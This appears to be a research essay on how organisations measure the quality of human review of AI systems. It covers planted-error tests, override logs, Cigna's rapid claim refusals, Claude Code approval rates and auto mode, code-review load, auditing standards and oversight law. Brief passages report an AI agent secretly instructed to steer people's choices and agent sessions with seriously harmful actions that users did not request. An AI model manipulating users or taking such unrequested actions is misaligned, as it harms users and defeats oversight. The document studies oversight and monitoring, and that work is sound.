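ρ = share of all outputs that are wrong and get through ÷ (AI error rate × miss rate on planted errors)

If an agent is wrong on 2% of claims and reviewers miss 20% of planted errors, 0.4% of all claims should be wrong and still pass review. If a thorough reinvestigation finds that the true figure is 1%, then ρ is 2.5. The reviewers are missing half of the agent's own errors, so the planted ones were too easy or of the wrong kind. Ghanem reports no data. He recommends keeping the test cases secret and changing them regularly, since anyone who learns them can prepare for them.

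### Escalated cases, approvals and board papers

The method is easiest to extend to middle managers who decide escalated claims. The manager in the claims example sees 100 a week. If 25 of these are wrong, adding five planted errors a week would raise the share of wrong decisions from 25% to about 29%. This should change the manager's expectations little, and it would give 50 results in ten weeks. Each planted claim needs a note from a frontline reviewer. Some notes should point to the wrong problem, to test whether the manager reads the file or relies on the note.

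Testing whether a manager notices patterns is harder. The insurer could falsify one product's refusal rate in a weekly report, but a manager who believed the figure might halt the agent and leave real customers waiting. The false figure could also hide a real fault in the same product. A report marked as practice avoids both problems. If the insurer wants to test the manager without warning, someone has to step in before the manager acts and supply the true figures straight away. That person should come from outside the manager's team, such as from internal audit, because the manager may be responsible for the frontline reviewers' tests.

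Pistillo and colleagues suggest testing executives by planting flawed proposals from AI agents among the decisions that a company reserves for people, such as whether to release a system, and measuring how many of the flawed proposals the executives override. They cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option that their AI agent had secretly been told to favour. This is a reason to run the test, but they give no results from executives.

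A safer version is an exercise in which the executive gets an AI-written summary of an approval file. The full file shows that the agent wrongly refuses one claim in five on a single product, but the summary leaves this out. Litvak's results suggest that omissions are worth testing, at least for AI reviewers. An assessor would record whether the executive asked for results by product, opened the file, or approved the agent on the summary alone. Some executives should get an accurate summary of a sound system, so the assessor can also count false alarms.

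A board exercise should be announced. Directors would receive a report on an invented insurer a week in advance, with every page marked as an exercise, and would discuss it for the 15 minutes they normally have. They would know that it might contain a serious defect, but not whether it did or where. One version could contain the rise in refusals from the claims example, with the figures for each product in an appendix. A second version, used on another occasion, would contain no defect. If the chair takes part, someone else, such as an outside assessor, has to keep the answer.

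Directors who expect a planted error will probably read more carefully than usual, so a board that finds it may still miss a similar one in an ordinary quarter. Missing the error is stronger evidence than finding it, because a board that misses an error it was looking for is unlikely to do better in normal meetings. Even a single result can help the board decide what to change, such as moving the product figures from the appendix to the first page.

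### Consent and the risk of deceiving directors

Reviewers can agree to be tested without knowing when it will happen. All 14 radiologists in the hospital study gave written consent, and an ethics board approved the study. An insurer could tell its reviewers that planted claims will appear, who will see the scores and whether a low score could affect their jobs. In some countries it may also have to consult employee representatives. To protect customers' privacy, planted claims should not reveal who made the original claim.

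Secretly giving directors a false report is much riskier. Directors have legal duties to oversee the company with care, and they depend on executives for most of what they know. Delaware law, which governs many large US companies, protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers. An executive who falsified such a report, even for a test, would undermine that reliance and might breach their own duties. The board could also withdraw a product or inform a regulator before anyone corrected the false figures. The rules differ between countries, so a company should get legal advice before it tests directors without warning.

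Secret tests could also make real review worse. Once directors learn that a past report was deliberately false, they may suspect that the next alarming figure is another test and lose time checking whether it is real.

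## Records of how people review deployed systems

Organisations can also study review using logs from claims software and coding tools, which record what each reviewer approved, changed or passed up to a manager, and when. These logs cover every case on ordinary days, and collecting them doesn't require planting test cases or deceiving anyone. But they seldom show what the correct decision was, so most of the figures in them have more than one explanation.

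### Five common figures and what they can mean

The figures below are invented ones for the insurer with the claims agent.

| Figure in the records | Innocent explanation | Worrying explanation | What would help to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| The override rate falls from 6% to 1% | An update fixed the agent's commonest mistakes | Reviewers have stopped reading the files | Expert re-review of a random sample of approvals |
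| The median review takes 40 seconds | Most claims are simple and the screen is well laid out | Reviewers read only the agent's summary | Whether difficult claims take longer, and whether reviewers open the file |
| Escalations fall from 20 a day to five | Managers clarified the rules, so reviewers can settle more claims themselves | Reviewers are afraid of looking slow or unsure | Errors among the doubtful claims that reviewers kept |
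| Customers win 60% of appeals | Customers sent new documents with their appeals | Reviewers approve refusals that the file already contradicts | Whether the winning evidence was in the original file |
| 10% of claims paid after an override prove fraudulent | Reviewers take on hard cases and get nine in ten right | Reviewers give in to persistent customers | The fraud rate among similar claims that the agent proposed to pay |

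The timing of a drop in the override rate can help explain it. If the rate drops in the week of a software update and then stays level, the update probably caused it. A slow decline while the agent stays the same looks more like fading attention. The spread of review times is often more useful than the average. A reviewer who spends 40 seconds on both a two-page claim and a 60-page one is unlikely to have read the longer one. However, the software records how long a file stayed open, which may include a phone call or a coffee break.

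These figures are useful for assessing frontline reviewers and, to a lesser extent, middle managers who decide escalated claims. Executives and boards leave too few entries in these records for a rate to be very informative.

### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

In 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum published figures from internal documents of Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors used a system called PXDX to refuse more than 300,000 requests for payment, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with 20,000 hours at the four minutes per claim in the claims agent example.

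PXDX was a matching program, much simpler than a modern AI agent. It checked the tests and treatments on each claim against a list that Cigna accepted for the patient's diagnosis, and flagged mismatches. According to former employees, doctors then signed the refusals in batches without seeing any patient records. One former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 took about ten seconds.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". The company said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that describing its doctors as rejecting claims without examining them was "incorrect". It also said the reviews took place after treatment, so they did not deny anyone care. It did not answer detailed questions about the numbers.

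The innocent explanation for the 1.2 seconds is that the doctors had nothing left to decide. If the list was medically sound, a mismatch was enough to refuse a claim, and Cigna made the important judgement when it added a test to the list. ProPublica describes Cigna's 2014 decision to add a nerve test. The company estimated in a presentation that this would produce more than 17,800 further refusals a year, save roughly $2.4 million and "create a negative customer experience". The article quotes no estimate of how many of those refusals would be wrong. This is a single case, but it is closer to executive-level review than the doctors' review times are, and it suggests checking whether approval files include an expected error rate as well as expected savings.

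The worrying explanation is that doctors signed refusals without a medical review, which many US states require before an insurer refuses a claim on medical grounds.

Appeals could not show whether PXDX refusals were correct overall, because Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal, which would leave the other 95% of refusals unexamined. The result could also depend on who heard the appeal. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed when Cigna would not pay $350 for a vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, but an outside reviewer later overturned it. An insurer that counted only internal appeals would have recorded this refusal as correct.

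Cigna also sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how many PXDX cases they had cleared. A later ProPublica report, republished by PNHP, a US doctors' group that campaigns for public health insurance, covers other kinds of review at the company. It describes dashboards from early 2022 that gave a handling time of four minutes for a request to approve treatment in advance. Debby Day, a former Cigna medical director, recalled colleagues telling her that they could not do a good job in that time. Where a company sets a target like this, recorded times partly reflect the target, so an average close to four minutes is weak evidence of how much time each case needed.

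Two members of Cigna health plans, Suzanne Kisting-Leung and Ayesha Smiley, sued the company in a federal court in California in 2023. The Hospitalist reports that they accused Cigna of breaking state rules requiring a "thorough, fair, and objective" review of each claim. In March 2025 the court dismissed part of the complaint and let the rest go ahead. Courts assume at that stage that the allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish how the doctors had reviewed the claims. A court or public inquiry can require a company to hand over logs that journalists have to get from insiders.

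### Permission prompts and automatic approval

Coding agents leave more detailed records of review than insurers do, because the software logs every permission request and every answer. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask the user before each action by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests but rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented.

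Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users approve requests by reflex, but the rate alone does not establish this. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a user who judged every request perfectly would approve 99.9% of them. The contrast with the approval rate for plans is also hard to interpret, because a user may reject a sound plan just to change a detail.

An experiment commissioned by Anthropic provides better evidence. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research firm for a coding study. Partway through each session, the study altered one request to show a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and fell to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, software that checks each command in place of the user, blocked 89% of the same commands.

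The testers had no code of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than developers at work. Anthropic does not report how often they refused safe commands, so it is unclear how well they could tell harmful commands from safe ones. It published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had a commercial interest in the comparison. It still recommends that people review the agent's actions before high-stakes changes to live systems.

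Based on the published counts, adding human review to auto mode would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers caught six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode missed, or 5%, compared with 15% of those that auto mode blocked. The commands the software missed were therefore harder for people to notice too, so human review would have added less than if people and software had made their mistakes independently.

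Approval rates leave out people who have turned off approval requests. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips these requests. If the least attentive users turn them off, the recorded approval rate falls, and review appears to have become more careful.

The company also used an AI model to grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users choose the mode themselves, and some may keep manual approval for their riskiest work, which would make manual approval look worse than it is.

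Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares users by experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, while those with 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often while it worked. They did so in about 9% of turns (a turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

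Anthropic suggests that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch for trouble. The Decoder drew a less favorable conclusion from the same data, that these users give the agent more freedom without intervening much more often. Differences in users and tasks could also explain the pattern. People who reach 750 sessions are those who liked the agent enough to keep using it, and they may give it harder tasks that need more correction.

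People sometimes interrupt an AI agent for reasons other than objecting to its work. When Anthropic had its model sort 500,000 interruptions by cause, it found that in 32% the user supplied missing technical context or corrected something. In 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone. An organisation that counted every interruption as a caught error would greatly overstate how well its people review.

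The timing of human intervention also matters. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* used an AI model to analyse 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The error typically entered about a fifth of the way through, and in 72% of the runs the log contained evidence against it before the failure. The study did not involve human reviewers, but an organisation could apply the method to its own failures by finding the first log line that contradicted the error, then checking whether a reviewer had it on screen and what that person did next.

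Auto mode will make older and newer records hard to compare. Since August 2026, new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans have used it by default. The agent returns to manual approval if the software blocks it three times in a row or 20 times in a session. Users therefore see fewer routine requests, and a larger share of the requests they see may be dangerous. A rise in refusals won't necessarily mean that users have become more careful.

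### Code that arrives faster than people can review it

A log of approvals can miss most of the work that developers put into oversight. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* draws on interviews with 17 developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft. The developers rarely watched an agent while it ran. Many prepared the plan carefully, split the work into small pieces and looked at test results at the end. If a developer spends an hour on the plan and then approves the result in a minute, the log may leave out the hour of planning.

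Weak review could also look thorough in the same log. One participant shipped a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They reviewed every line and found that the lines "looked legit". Developers also adjusted their effort to the job. Some read every line of code that colleagues would depend on, while others let the agent run freely on prototypes, so an average review time may not describe either kind of work accurately.

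A much larger set of records comes from a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their output, measured as merged pull requests per engineer, within 12 months. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues normally review before it merges with the shared version. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached its target in the tenth month.

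| | Before the AI target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests, compared with early 2025 | 1 | 3.1 |
| People acting as reviewers, compared with early 2025 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written comment from a person | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by AI | about 19% | about 84% |

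There were about 310 pull requests at the end for every 100 at the start. The number that received a written human comment therefore rose from about 39 to 65, although their share nearly halved. The number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to 99. An approval rate calculated only from reviewed pull requests would leave out those 99.

Reviewers may approve without comment because the AI reviewer has already raised everything worth raising, or because they have no time. Lack of time fits better here, because the load per reviewer doubled while the typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, and most of the extra work consisted of approvals without comment.

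AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge. Reviewers may have read them more closely, since the changes also received about 9% more comments, or the changes may have waited longer in the queue. He and colleagues found no increase in rounds of review, but *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. Neither figure measures how many defects the reviewers found.

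The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and He and colleagues see no evidence of a sudden drop in quality. But the share fell partly because output grew so fast. For a developer with typical AI use in April 2026, the estimated number of reversals was 1.4 times as high as before, while total output was 1.8 times as high. A manager who saw only the percentage would think reversals had become less common. Neither figure would include problems that take a year to appear.

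These records describe frontline review, but they are also relevant to executives. The chief technology officer's chosen measure showed that output had doubled, but it did not show the change in who reviewed the code. An executive who approves an AI system and then tracks only its output could miss the same change.

Comparisons between groups can also mislead when a few people account for most of the difference. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* measured how often someone other than the author reviewed a change in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. The rate was about 80% for changes with no trace of AI use and typically 8.1 percentage points lower for changes with one. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so a few very active contributors may have produced most of it. If so, a rule for everyone would not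 address the cause.

Adding AI reviewers does not clearly reduce the load on human reviewers. In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers who used AI review did not report less difficulty keeping up with the volume of code. Some companies no longer try to have people review code. StrongDM, a software firm, instructs its agents that people must not review the code, so a human review rate of zero there would reflect company policy.

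### Managers who overrule a hiring test

The best-known study of whether managers' overrides help is *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), in which the economists Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. The test graded applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could overrule it. The economists counted an exception when a manager hired someone while a better-graded applicant was available, then looked at how long the people hired stayed in the job.

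Employees hired with the help of the test stayed about 15% longer. Among managers with similar applicants to choose from, those who overruled the test more often hired people who left sooner. Managers might have overruled it because they learned something useful in the interview, or because they were mistaken or biased. If useful knowledge had been the main reason, managers who overruled the test more often should have had better results.

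The finding is an average, so some of the exceptions may have been wise. Length of stay is also a narrow measure, since a firm might accept a shorter stay from a better worker. The managers judged one applicant at a time, so the result applies best to middle managers who decide escalated cases.

Evidence from child welfare is more favourable to human judgement. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, 2020) studied a hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect the county should investigate, and software gives them a risk score. A technical fault had made the software display some wrong scores, and the researchers could work out the correct ones. Call workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval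 to override it. Some of the evidence therefore covers frontline and middle-management review together.

The two studies are compatible because they measured different things. Hoffman, Kahn and Li estimated how much managers' discretion worsened results when a test worked as intended. De-Arteaga and colleagues looked at whether people resisted software that had gone wrong. A firm that banned overrides because they worsen results on average would also lose its protection against software faults.

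The quality of the information reviewers have probably matters too. Call workers had the caller's account and could look up records about the family, neither of which depended on the faulty score. According to former Cigna employees, the company's doctors had only the mismatch that the program had flagged.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

Records of an override can show how the chosen option turned out, but not how the alternative would have. For example, a manager who rejects an applicant never finds out how that person would have done in the job. Himabindu Lakkaraju, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues named this *The Selective Labels Problem* in a 2017 paper.

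Suppose the claims agent proposes to refuse 1,000 claims, 300 of which are valid. Two reviewers work through the same 1,000.

| | Reviewer D | Reviewer E |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed refusals overridden and paid | 100 | 20 |
| Valid claims among those paid | 90 | 20 |
| Share of overrides that were right | 90% | 100% |
| Valid claims still refused | 210 | 280 |
| Hit rate | 30% | 7% |

If fraud eventually comes to light, the insurer can fill in the first three rows from its ordinary records, and Reviewer E looks better on those. The last two rows, which need other data, show that Reviewer D caught more than four times as many of the agent's mistakes. If the insurer scored reviewers by how their overrides turned out, they would learn to override only when they were certain.

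Claims decisions are easier to assess than hiring decisions, because experts could re-review a random sample of refused claims to estimate the missing data. Re-reviewing a rejected job application would not show how long the person would have stayed in the job.

Hoffman, Kahn and Li avoided part of the problem by comparing managers instead of individual decisions. They needed to know only how each manager's hires did on average, not how rejected applicants would have performed. This works if the managers have similar applicants. If managers in difficult locations have worse applicants and also make more exceptions, the exceptions will appear to cause poor results that are due to the location.

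Another method relies on some reviewers being more lenient than others. Suppose an insurer assigns claims to reviewers at random. A lenient reviewer pays 950 out of 1,000, and 40 of these turn out to be fraudulent. A stricter reviewer pays 900 out of 1,000, and 28 of these turn out to be fraudulent. An analyst takes the lenient reviewer's 950 paid claims, whose outcomes are all known, and removes the 50 that the agent had scored as most suspicious. If only 15 of the remaining 900 are fraudulent, the agent would have done better than the stricter reviewer while refusing the same number of claims. Lakkaraju and colleagues call this technique contraction. It gives no information about the claims that even the lenient reviewer refused, and it fails if managers give the hardest claims to the strictest reviewers.

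Random or nearly random assignment can also show whose overrides help. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, used it to study judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. An average across all the judges would have hidden these skilled judges. An employer would need many decisions per person to find similarly skilled reviewers among its own staff, which is realistic for frontline staff and some middle managers.

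When a software fault displays wrong scores, as in Allegheny County, researchers don't need outcome data because they can compare the displayed score with the correct one, as in a planted-error test. Organisations can keep the logs from before the repair and check which reviewers resisted the wrong outputs.

An organisation can also create some of the missing outcomes on purpose. An insurer could pay a small random sample of the low-value claims that its agent and reviewers would refuse, and investigate them afterwards. The insurer would bear the cost, and the customers would lose nothing. Doing the same in child welfare would be indefensible, because it would mean leaving a random sample of worrying reports uninvestigated.

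Records of executives' approvals have the same gap. If an executive approves two AI systems and turns down ten, the company learns the error rates of only the two. An executive who turns down anything doubtful can keep a clean record while blocking systems that would have worked well. The company could run a rejected system in the background for a month, recording its proposals without acting on them, and have experts check a sample. This would estimate the system's error rate, but not how many of its errors reviewers would have caught while handling a full day's work.

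## Audits and inspections of managers' and executives' review

Software logs can show that a manager opened a report, but not whether the manager would have caught a serious error in it. Financial auditors have had to judge this for years. US law requires listed companies to assess their controls over financial reporting, and at larger companies an outside auditor examines those controls too. Many of these controls consist of a manager reading a report and asking about anything unusual. Auditors call this a management review control, and how they test it is a useful model for auditing middle managers who review AI decisions.

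### How auditors test a manager's review

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of companies listed in the US, distinguishes a control's design from its operation. Under its standard AS 2201, a control is well designed if it would prevent or detect serious misstatements when a competent person with enough authority carries it out as intended. It operates effectively if such a person does carry it out that way. Auditors can test this by questioning staff, watching them work, inspecting documents or repeating the control themselves, but questioning staff is not enough on its own.

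*Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (PCAOB, 2013) warns that a manager's sign-off provides little or no evidence by itself that a review was effective. The auditor has to find out what the manager expected to see, how large a difference would have led the manager to investigate, and how the manager resolved any differences above that size. The auditor also has to test the data in the report the manager reviewed, because even a careful reader may not notice that a figure is wrong. The auditor should also consider how detailed the review was, because a manager who compares only totals can miss two large errors that cancel each other out.

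In a 2012 report on its inspections of large audit firms, the PCAOB found that in 46 of 309 audits (15%) the firm had too little evidence for its opinion on the company's controls. Weak testing of management review controls was one of the recurring problems. This shows that trained outsiders can also accept poor evidence of a review. The 15% figure does not measure how often managers miss errors.

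### A weekly report on an AI agent

The same questions work for the middle manager in the claims example, who has an hour a week to read a report on 5,000 decisions by the AI agent.

| What the auditor asks | Weak evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|
| What did the manager expect to see? | "Refusals looked normal" | An expected refusal rate for each product, which the manager wrote down before the report arrived |
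| What difference leads to an inquiry? | "Anything significant" | A fixed limit, such as a refusal rate of twice the expected level |
| Is the data reliable? | The report comes from the official system | The auditor rebuilds one week's figures from the claim files |
| What did the manager do about a difference? | A note that blames the weather | A comparison with other products, and a record of the files the manager opened |
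| Did anything change? | A signature | An order to pause refusals, and a log showing that they stopped |

Whether the manager finds the outdated policy terms can depend on the choice of limit. The affected product has 250 claims a week, and when its refusal rate jumps from 4% to 20%, the overall weekly rate rises only from 4% to 4.8%. If the manager investigates only when the overall rate moves by a percentage point, the fault can continue indefinitely, however carefully the manager reads the report. An auditor can find this weakness in the design without checking any claims.

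Suppose the manager instead investigates any product whose refusal rate reaches 8%. This would almost certainly catch the fault in its first full week. If the insurer has 20 products of this size and refusals otherwise vary only by chance, the 8% limit would also cause about three false alarms a year. Storms would cause more, but checking a few extra products is worthwhile to find a fault that harms eight customers a day.

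The report could still fail to show the fault if the data is wrong. For example, the agent might ask customers for another document instead of refusing their claims, and the software might count those claims as open. The refusal rate would then stay at 4%. To check for this, the auditor can sample claims and see whether each appears in the report under the right product and result. The auditor should work from the original files, because the agent may have assigned the product and result labels itself.

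An auditor can roughly estimate a manager's hit rate by repeating the manager's review. Suppose the auditor finds 12 cases in a year of old reports where a product exceeded the limit. If the manager investigated nine of them, the manager followed up 75% of the warnings. The manager's hit rate for real faults may be lower, because some faults never push a product past the limit.

### Effective challenge in US bank supervision

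US bank regulators have a standard for the people who check statistical models, such as those that estimate whether a borrower will repay. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance that became known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. It called for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limits and bring about changes. This depends on three things:

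- **Incentives.** The challengers are sufficiently separate from the people who built the model, and their pay and the bank's culture support criticism.
- **Competence.** They know enough about models to analyse and criticise this one.
- **Influence.** They have the authority and standing to get the model changed, with support from senior management.

The standard is most useful for judging the advice that executives receive before they approve a system. It doesn't describe frontline review or a typical middle manager's job, because specialist staff usually do the work it covers. An auditor could list the specialists' objections over the past two years and trace what happened to each. If executives accepted the risk every time and never changed a model, the specialists may lack influence. If there were no objections, the record is harder to interpret, because either the models were good or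 the specialists had stopped objecting.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026, and the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted the same text. It keeps the idea of effective challenge but now lists expertise, independence and organisational standing as the requirements. The agencies write that the quality of a model check depends on its rigour, not on the checkers' position in the organisation. Internal auditors should generally judge whether the specialists' checks are rigorous and effective rather than repeat them.

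The new guidance is of limited use for reviewing AI agents because it excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving". It also excludes simple rule-based software, so it probably wouldn't cover a bank's equivalent of Cigna's claim-matching program. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it, but they can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or unsafe practices. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) mentions a plan to ask banks for information about their use of AI, including agents.

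Unnamed sources told Reuters that the three agencies were asking banks how they approve, monitor and audit agents' actions, whether people remained involved in key decisions, and how banks could shut down an autonomous system (Khaleej Times, *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say*, 2026). *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the state regulators' umbrella group has published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks.

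On 4 November 2026 the OCC gave its examiners a framework for AI, which the federal government now calls "super intelligence". The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) covers banks' everyday use of the technology. According to a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026), examiners should give more weight to the consequences of a failure and how freely a system can act than to how advanced it is. A simple agent that can start payments may therefore need stricter control than a sophisticated one that only drafts internal documents.

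The framework is more specific about reviewers than the April guidance. According to Greenberg Traurig, a reviewer may need expertise, information, capacity and authority to reject, change or stop an action, and large volumes of approvals can undermine the review. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) adds that monitoring may need to cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. Monitoring rare events would help with the outdated policy terms, which barely affect the insurer's average. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) points out that a single check before launch may not be enough for a system that changes with each model update or new prompt.

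The framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. The framework also has no mandatory scoring formula, so two examiners could disagree about whether the same reviewers have enough time.

### Executives who certify controls and approve systems

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a US-listed company to personally certify its quarterly and annual reports. They must confirm that they are responsible for the company's controls over disclosure and financial reporting, that they have evaluated its disclosure controls, and that they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about any significant weaknesses. An executive who knowingly makes a false certification can go to prison.

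The threat of prison gives executives a strong reason to ask questions, but the certificate provides little evidence of how well they review AI. At many companies, executives rely on similar statements that lower-level managers sign for their own departments. If those managers sign without checking, the executives' signatures add no new evidence.

The law also focuses on errors large enough to matter to investors. Suppose each of the eight customers wrongly refused every day is owed $500. If the fault lasts for half of a 65-day quarter, 260 customers lose a total of about $130,000. That is about 0.4% of the roughly $31 million the insurer pays on such claims in a quarter, so an auditor of its accounts might reasonably ignore it. The accounts could therefore be sound and the certificate accurate even though these customers were not paid.

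Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime covers a wider range of failures at banks, insurers and other financial firms. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in that person's area, regulators can act against the manager if they can show that he or she did not take reasonable steps to prevent or stop the breach. This makes it harder for executives to deny that they were responsible for AI.

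Regulators have applied similar expectations to executives who approve technology. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB Bank, £81,620 over the bank's failed move to a new computer system in 2018. The regulator found that he had not obtained enough assurance that the supplier was ready to run the system. An executive who approves an AI agent because its developer promises that it works is in a similar position, although the TSB case did not involve AI.

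An auditor who wants to know whether an executive's approval was informed could look for the following evidence:

- The version history of the approval file shows what the executive could have read on the day.
- The file includes known failures and separate results for each product or customer group.
- The executive wrote down an expected error rate and the conditions for suspending the system.
- The executive's questions led to a new test, a lower limit or a delay, or got an answer that dealt with the concern.
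- Staff told the executive when the system or its use changed.

Staff could produce most of these documents even if the executive didn't understand them, so the auditor could ask the executive, with no staff in the room, what the agent is not allowed to do and what would justify switching it off. Wrong answers would be strong evidence that the approval was uninformed, but right answers would be weaker evidence that it was informed, because the executive may have learned them for the interview.

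Changes after approval deserve particular attention. According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC suggests in its framework that banks document a system's purpose, permissions and conditions for suspension before launch and again after a material change. In the claims example, the product's terms changed but the agent did not. If the insurer counts only software updates as material changes, nobody will ask the executive to review the agent again.

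### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, including many that companies use for hiring and credit scoring. It divides this duty between the provider, who develops the system, and the deployer, who uses it.

Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, reproduce the full text. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

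- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- interrupt it so that it stops safely

The rules are stricter for systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm each identification before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for uses such as policing and border control.

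Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support those people. Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk, and keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. A company that deletes logs after six months could leave an annual auditor with no record of the first half of the year.

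These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that amendments in force since 27 July 2026 delayed them. Systems for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring have until 2 December 2027, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices has until 2 August 2028.

The claims agent would probably not be high-risk under the Act. The Act's list of high-risk uses in insurance covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, not household claims. An insurer that used AI to choose job applicants would have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements for that system.

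Articles 14 and 26 concern reviewers' abilities, but neither sets a share of errors that reviewers must catch. An employer could try to meet the requirement on automation bias by warning reviewers about that bias, but in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the warning about discrimination made no visible difference. Proof that reviewers took a training course is therefore weak evidence that they resist wrong recommendations.

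### When human involvement counts as meaningful

Data-protection law does cover the claims agent. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions made by a machine alone that have legal or similarly significant effects on people. Companies can therefore avoid some of its rules by involving a person, and regulators have had to decide how much that person must do.

European data-protection authorities said in 2018 guidelines that human oversight must be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The insurer's frontline reviewers have the authority to reverse a refusal, and an experienced claims handler has the competence. But a reviewer who reads only the agent's summary, which omits the version of the policy terms, has not considered all the relevant data. The middle manager,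 who reads the full file on escalated claims, is more likely to meet this requirement.

Under Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement. The UK Information Commissioner's Office's AI guidance says reviewers should weigh up a recommendation and consider other relevant factors, not apply it routinely. If reviewers usually agree with the AI, the organisation needs to be able to show that they genuinely assessed its output, or their decisions may count as solely automated.

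Courts can also apply the test. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that human involvement in some of Uber's decisions to deactivate drivers' accounts was not much more than symbolic.

The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) sets a more demanding standard, defining meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of decisions. A reviewer with authority, competence and a complete file would still fail this standard if the decisions got no better. The paper offers no legal interpretation, but organisations can use its definition to decide what to measure.

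When people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS proposes treating the system as though it made the decisions alone. It also recommends regular external audits that cover people as well as software. Auditors should examine how much reviewers depend on the system, whether they see its answer before forming their own view, whether they have enough time and information, and whether the organisation welcomes disagreement.

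One of the paper's examples is an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. Police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. The EDPS notes that this may reflect trust in the tool but also raises doubts about officers' independent judgement.

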